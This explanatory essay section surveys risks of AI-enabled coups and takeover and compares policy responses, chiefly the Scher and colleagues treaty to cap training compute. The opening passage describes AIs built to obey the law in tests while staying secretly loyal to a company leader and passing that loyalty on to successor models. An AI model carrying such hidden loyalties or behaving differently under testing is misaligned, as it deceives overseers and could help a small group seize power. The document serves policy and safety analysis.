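*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize a country. A leader with AIs loyal only to them would no longer need soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. The leader of an AI company might instead build AIs that obeyed the law in tests but were secretly loyal to the leader, and those AIs could pass this loyalty on to the next generation they helped build. Officials or company leaders could also keep the best AI to themselves and use it to develop weapons, plan strategy and persuade people until they were strong enough to take over.

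In an online post about their report, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compare a coup, in which an AI that does what its controllers want seizes power for them, with an AI takeover, in which a misaligned AI seizes power for itself. Better alignment reduces the danger of a takeover but could increase the danger of a coup, because a more obedient AI is more useful to a would-be dictator. They add that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the leading AI country first.

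*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, gives about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AIs reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold, the chance that they hold and fewer than 25 people end up in control is about 12 per cent.

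The estimate combines guesses with a simple model whose inputs are also guesses, and nonplus gives wide ranges, so the exact figure means little. The reasoning about who might seize power is more useful. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company would have to overcome its own government, which could see the danger and has the means to stop it.

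This counts against a single national project. It could bring a head of government and the leading AI company together, which would give the government less reason to restrain the company. But spreading AI freely could help an autocracy catch up with the democracies, so it wouldn't remove the danger either.

Davidson and colleagues recommend strict rules for using AI, checks for secret loyalties, and access to the best systems for several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no single company's AI controls all of them. This would be a good safeguard if the suppliers' AIs were similarly capable. If one AI were far ahead, its developers and the government would have to find any secret loyalties before using it, because the weaker AIs couldn't stop it afterwards.

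### Halting development

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. In TIME in 2023, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a hostile AI as an alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than humans. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a powerful enough AI under present conditions. Their proposal is therefore based on the intelligence-gap scenario, with either one such AI or many.

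Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explain how a halt could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (basic arithmetic steps). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models.

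Inspectors could enforce these limits because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Any group whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to reach the banned amount of training.

Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding better training methods. If training became three times as efficient each year, after four years a permitted run could achieve what takes 81 times as much compute today. The coalition would therefore also restrict research, but compliance would be hard to check, especially if AIs could do much of the research.

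Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain only six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped without making others stop, they might gain a couple of years. A halt that covered only cautious developers would leave less cautious ones in the lead, which is worse than no halt if the first superintelligence dominates everyone else.

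*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is modeled partly on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons but sets a stricter standard. The world has lived with India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquiring nuclear weapons. But there might be no second chance if even one country built a superintelligence that could destroy humanity, so the draft treats building one as comparable to a massive nuclear exchange.

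To enforce such a rule, treaty members might have to threaten a country that refused to stop, or even attack it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the gap, the risk of war could be worth taking. In the multi-faction scenario, members might go to war over an AI that other agents could have restrained.

The halt would have other drawbacks in that scenario. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. Their plan could also help authoritarian governments, though they think continued development would help those governments more. But the halt would reduce misuse, sudden unemployment and the risk of wars over AI, so some people who don't fear an AI takeover might still support it.

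Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against much smaller risks. By this argument, governments should stop development even if they think the intelligence-gap scenario is unlikely. A halt, unlike extinction, could be reversed later. Still, an agency with power over the world's chips might be reluctant to give up that power, and a delay of decades would lead to more deaths if better AI could have cured diseases.

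The largest practical difficulty is getting governments to agree. Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't yet exist. David Dalrymple (davidad), an AI safety researcher, has given up on a plan that needed the world to coordinate on using AI safely. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he now considers such coordination impossible, partly because China is trying to make its own advanced chips. He expects both rogue AIs and many aligned ones, so he has turned to mathematical tools that the aligned AIs could use to prove things.

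### The plans compared

| Plan | Scenario it assumes | If the multi-faction scenario comes true | If the intelligence-gap scenario comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading AI widely | Multi-faction | AIs check one another, but more people can misuse them | Weaker AIs can't stop the leader, or many AIs can each destroy humanity |
| Keeping any single AI from prevailing | Multi-faction | People can stop a takeover attempt and learn from it | Safety depends on what the strongest AIs want and whether they unite |
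| One careful project | Intelligence-gap | The project doesn't dominate, but fear of it may start a war | Everything depends on alignment and on who controls the AI |
| Halting development | Intelligence-gap | People lose benefits and risk conflict, but misuse falls | Humans stay safe as long as nobody breaks the halt |
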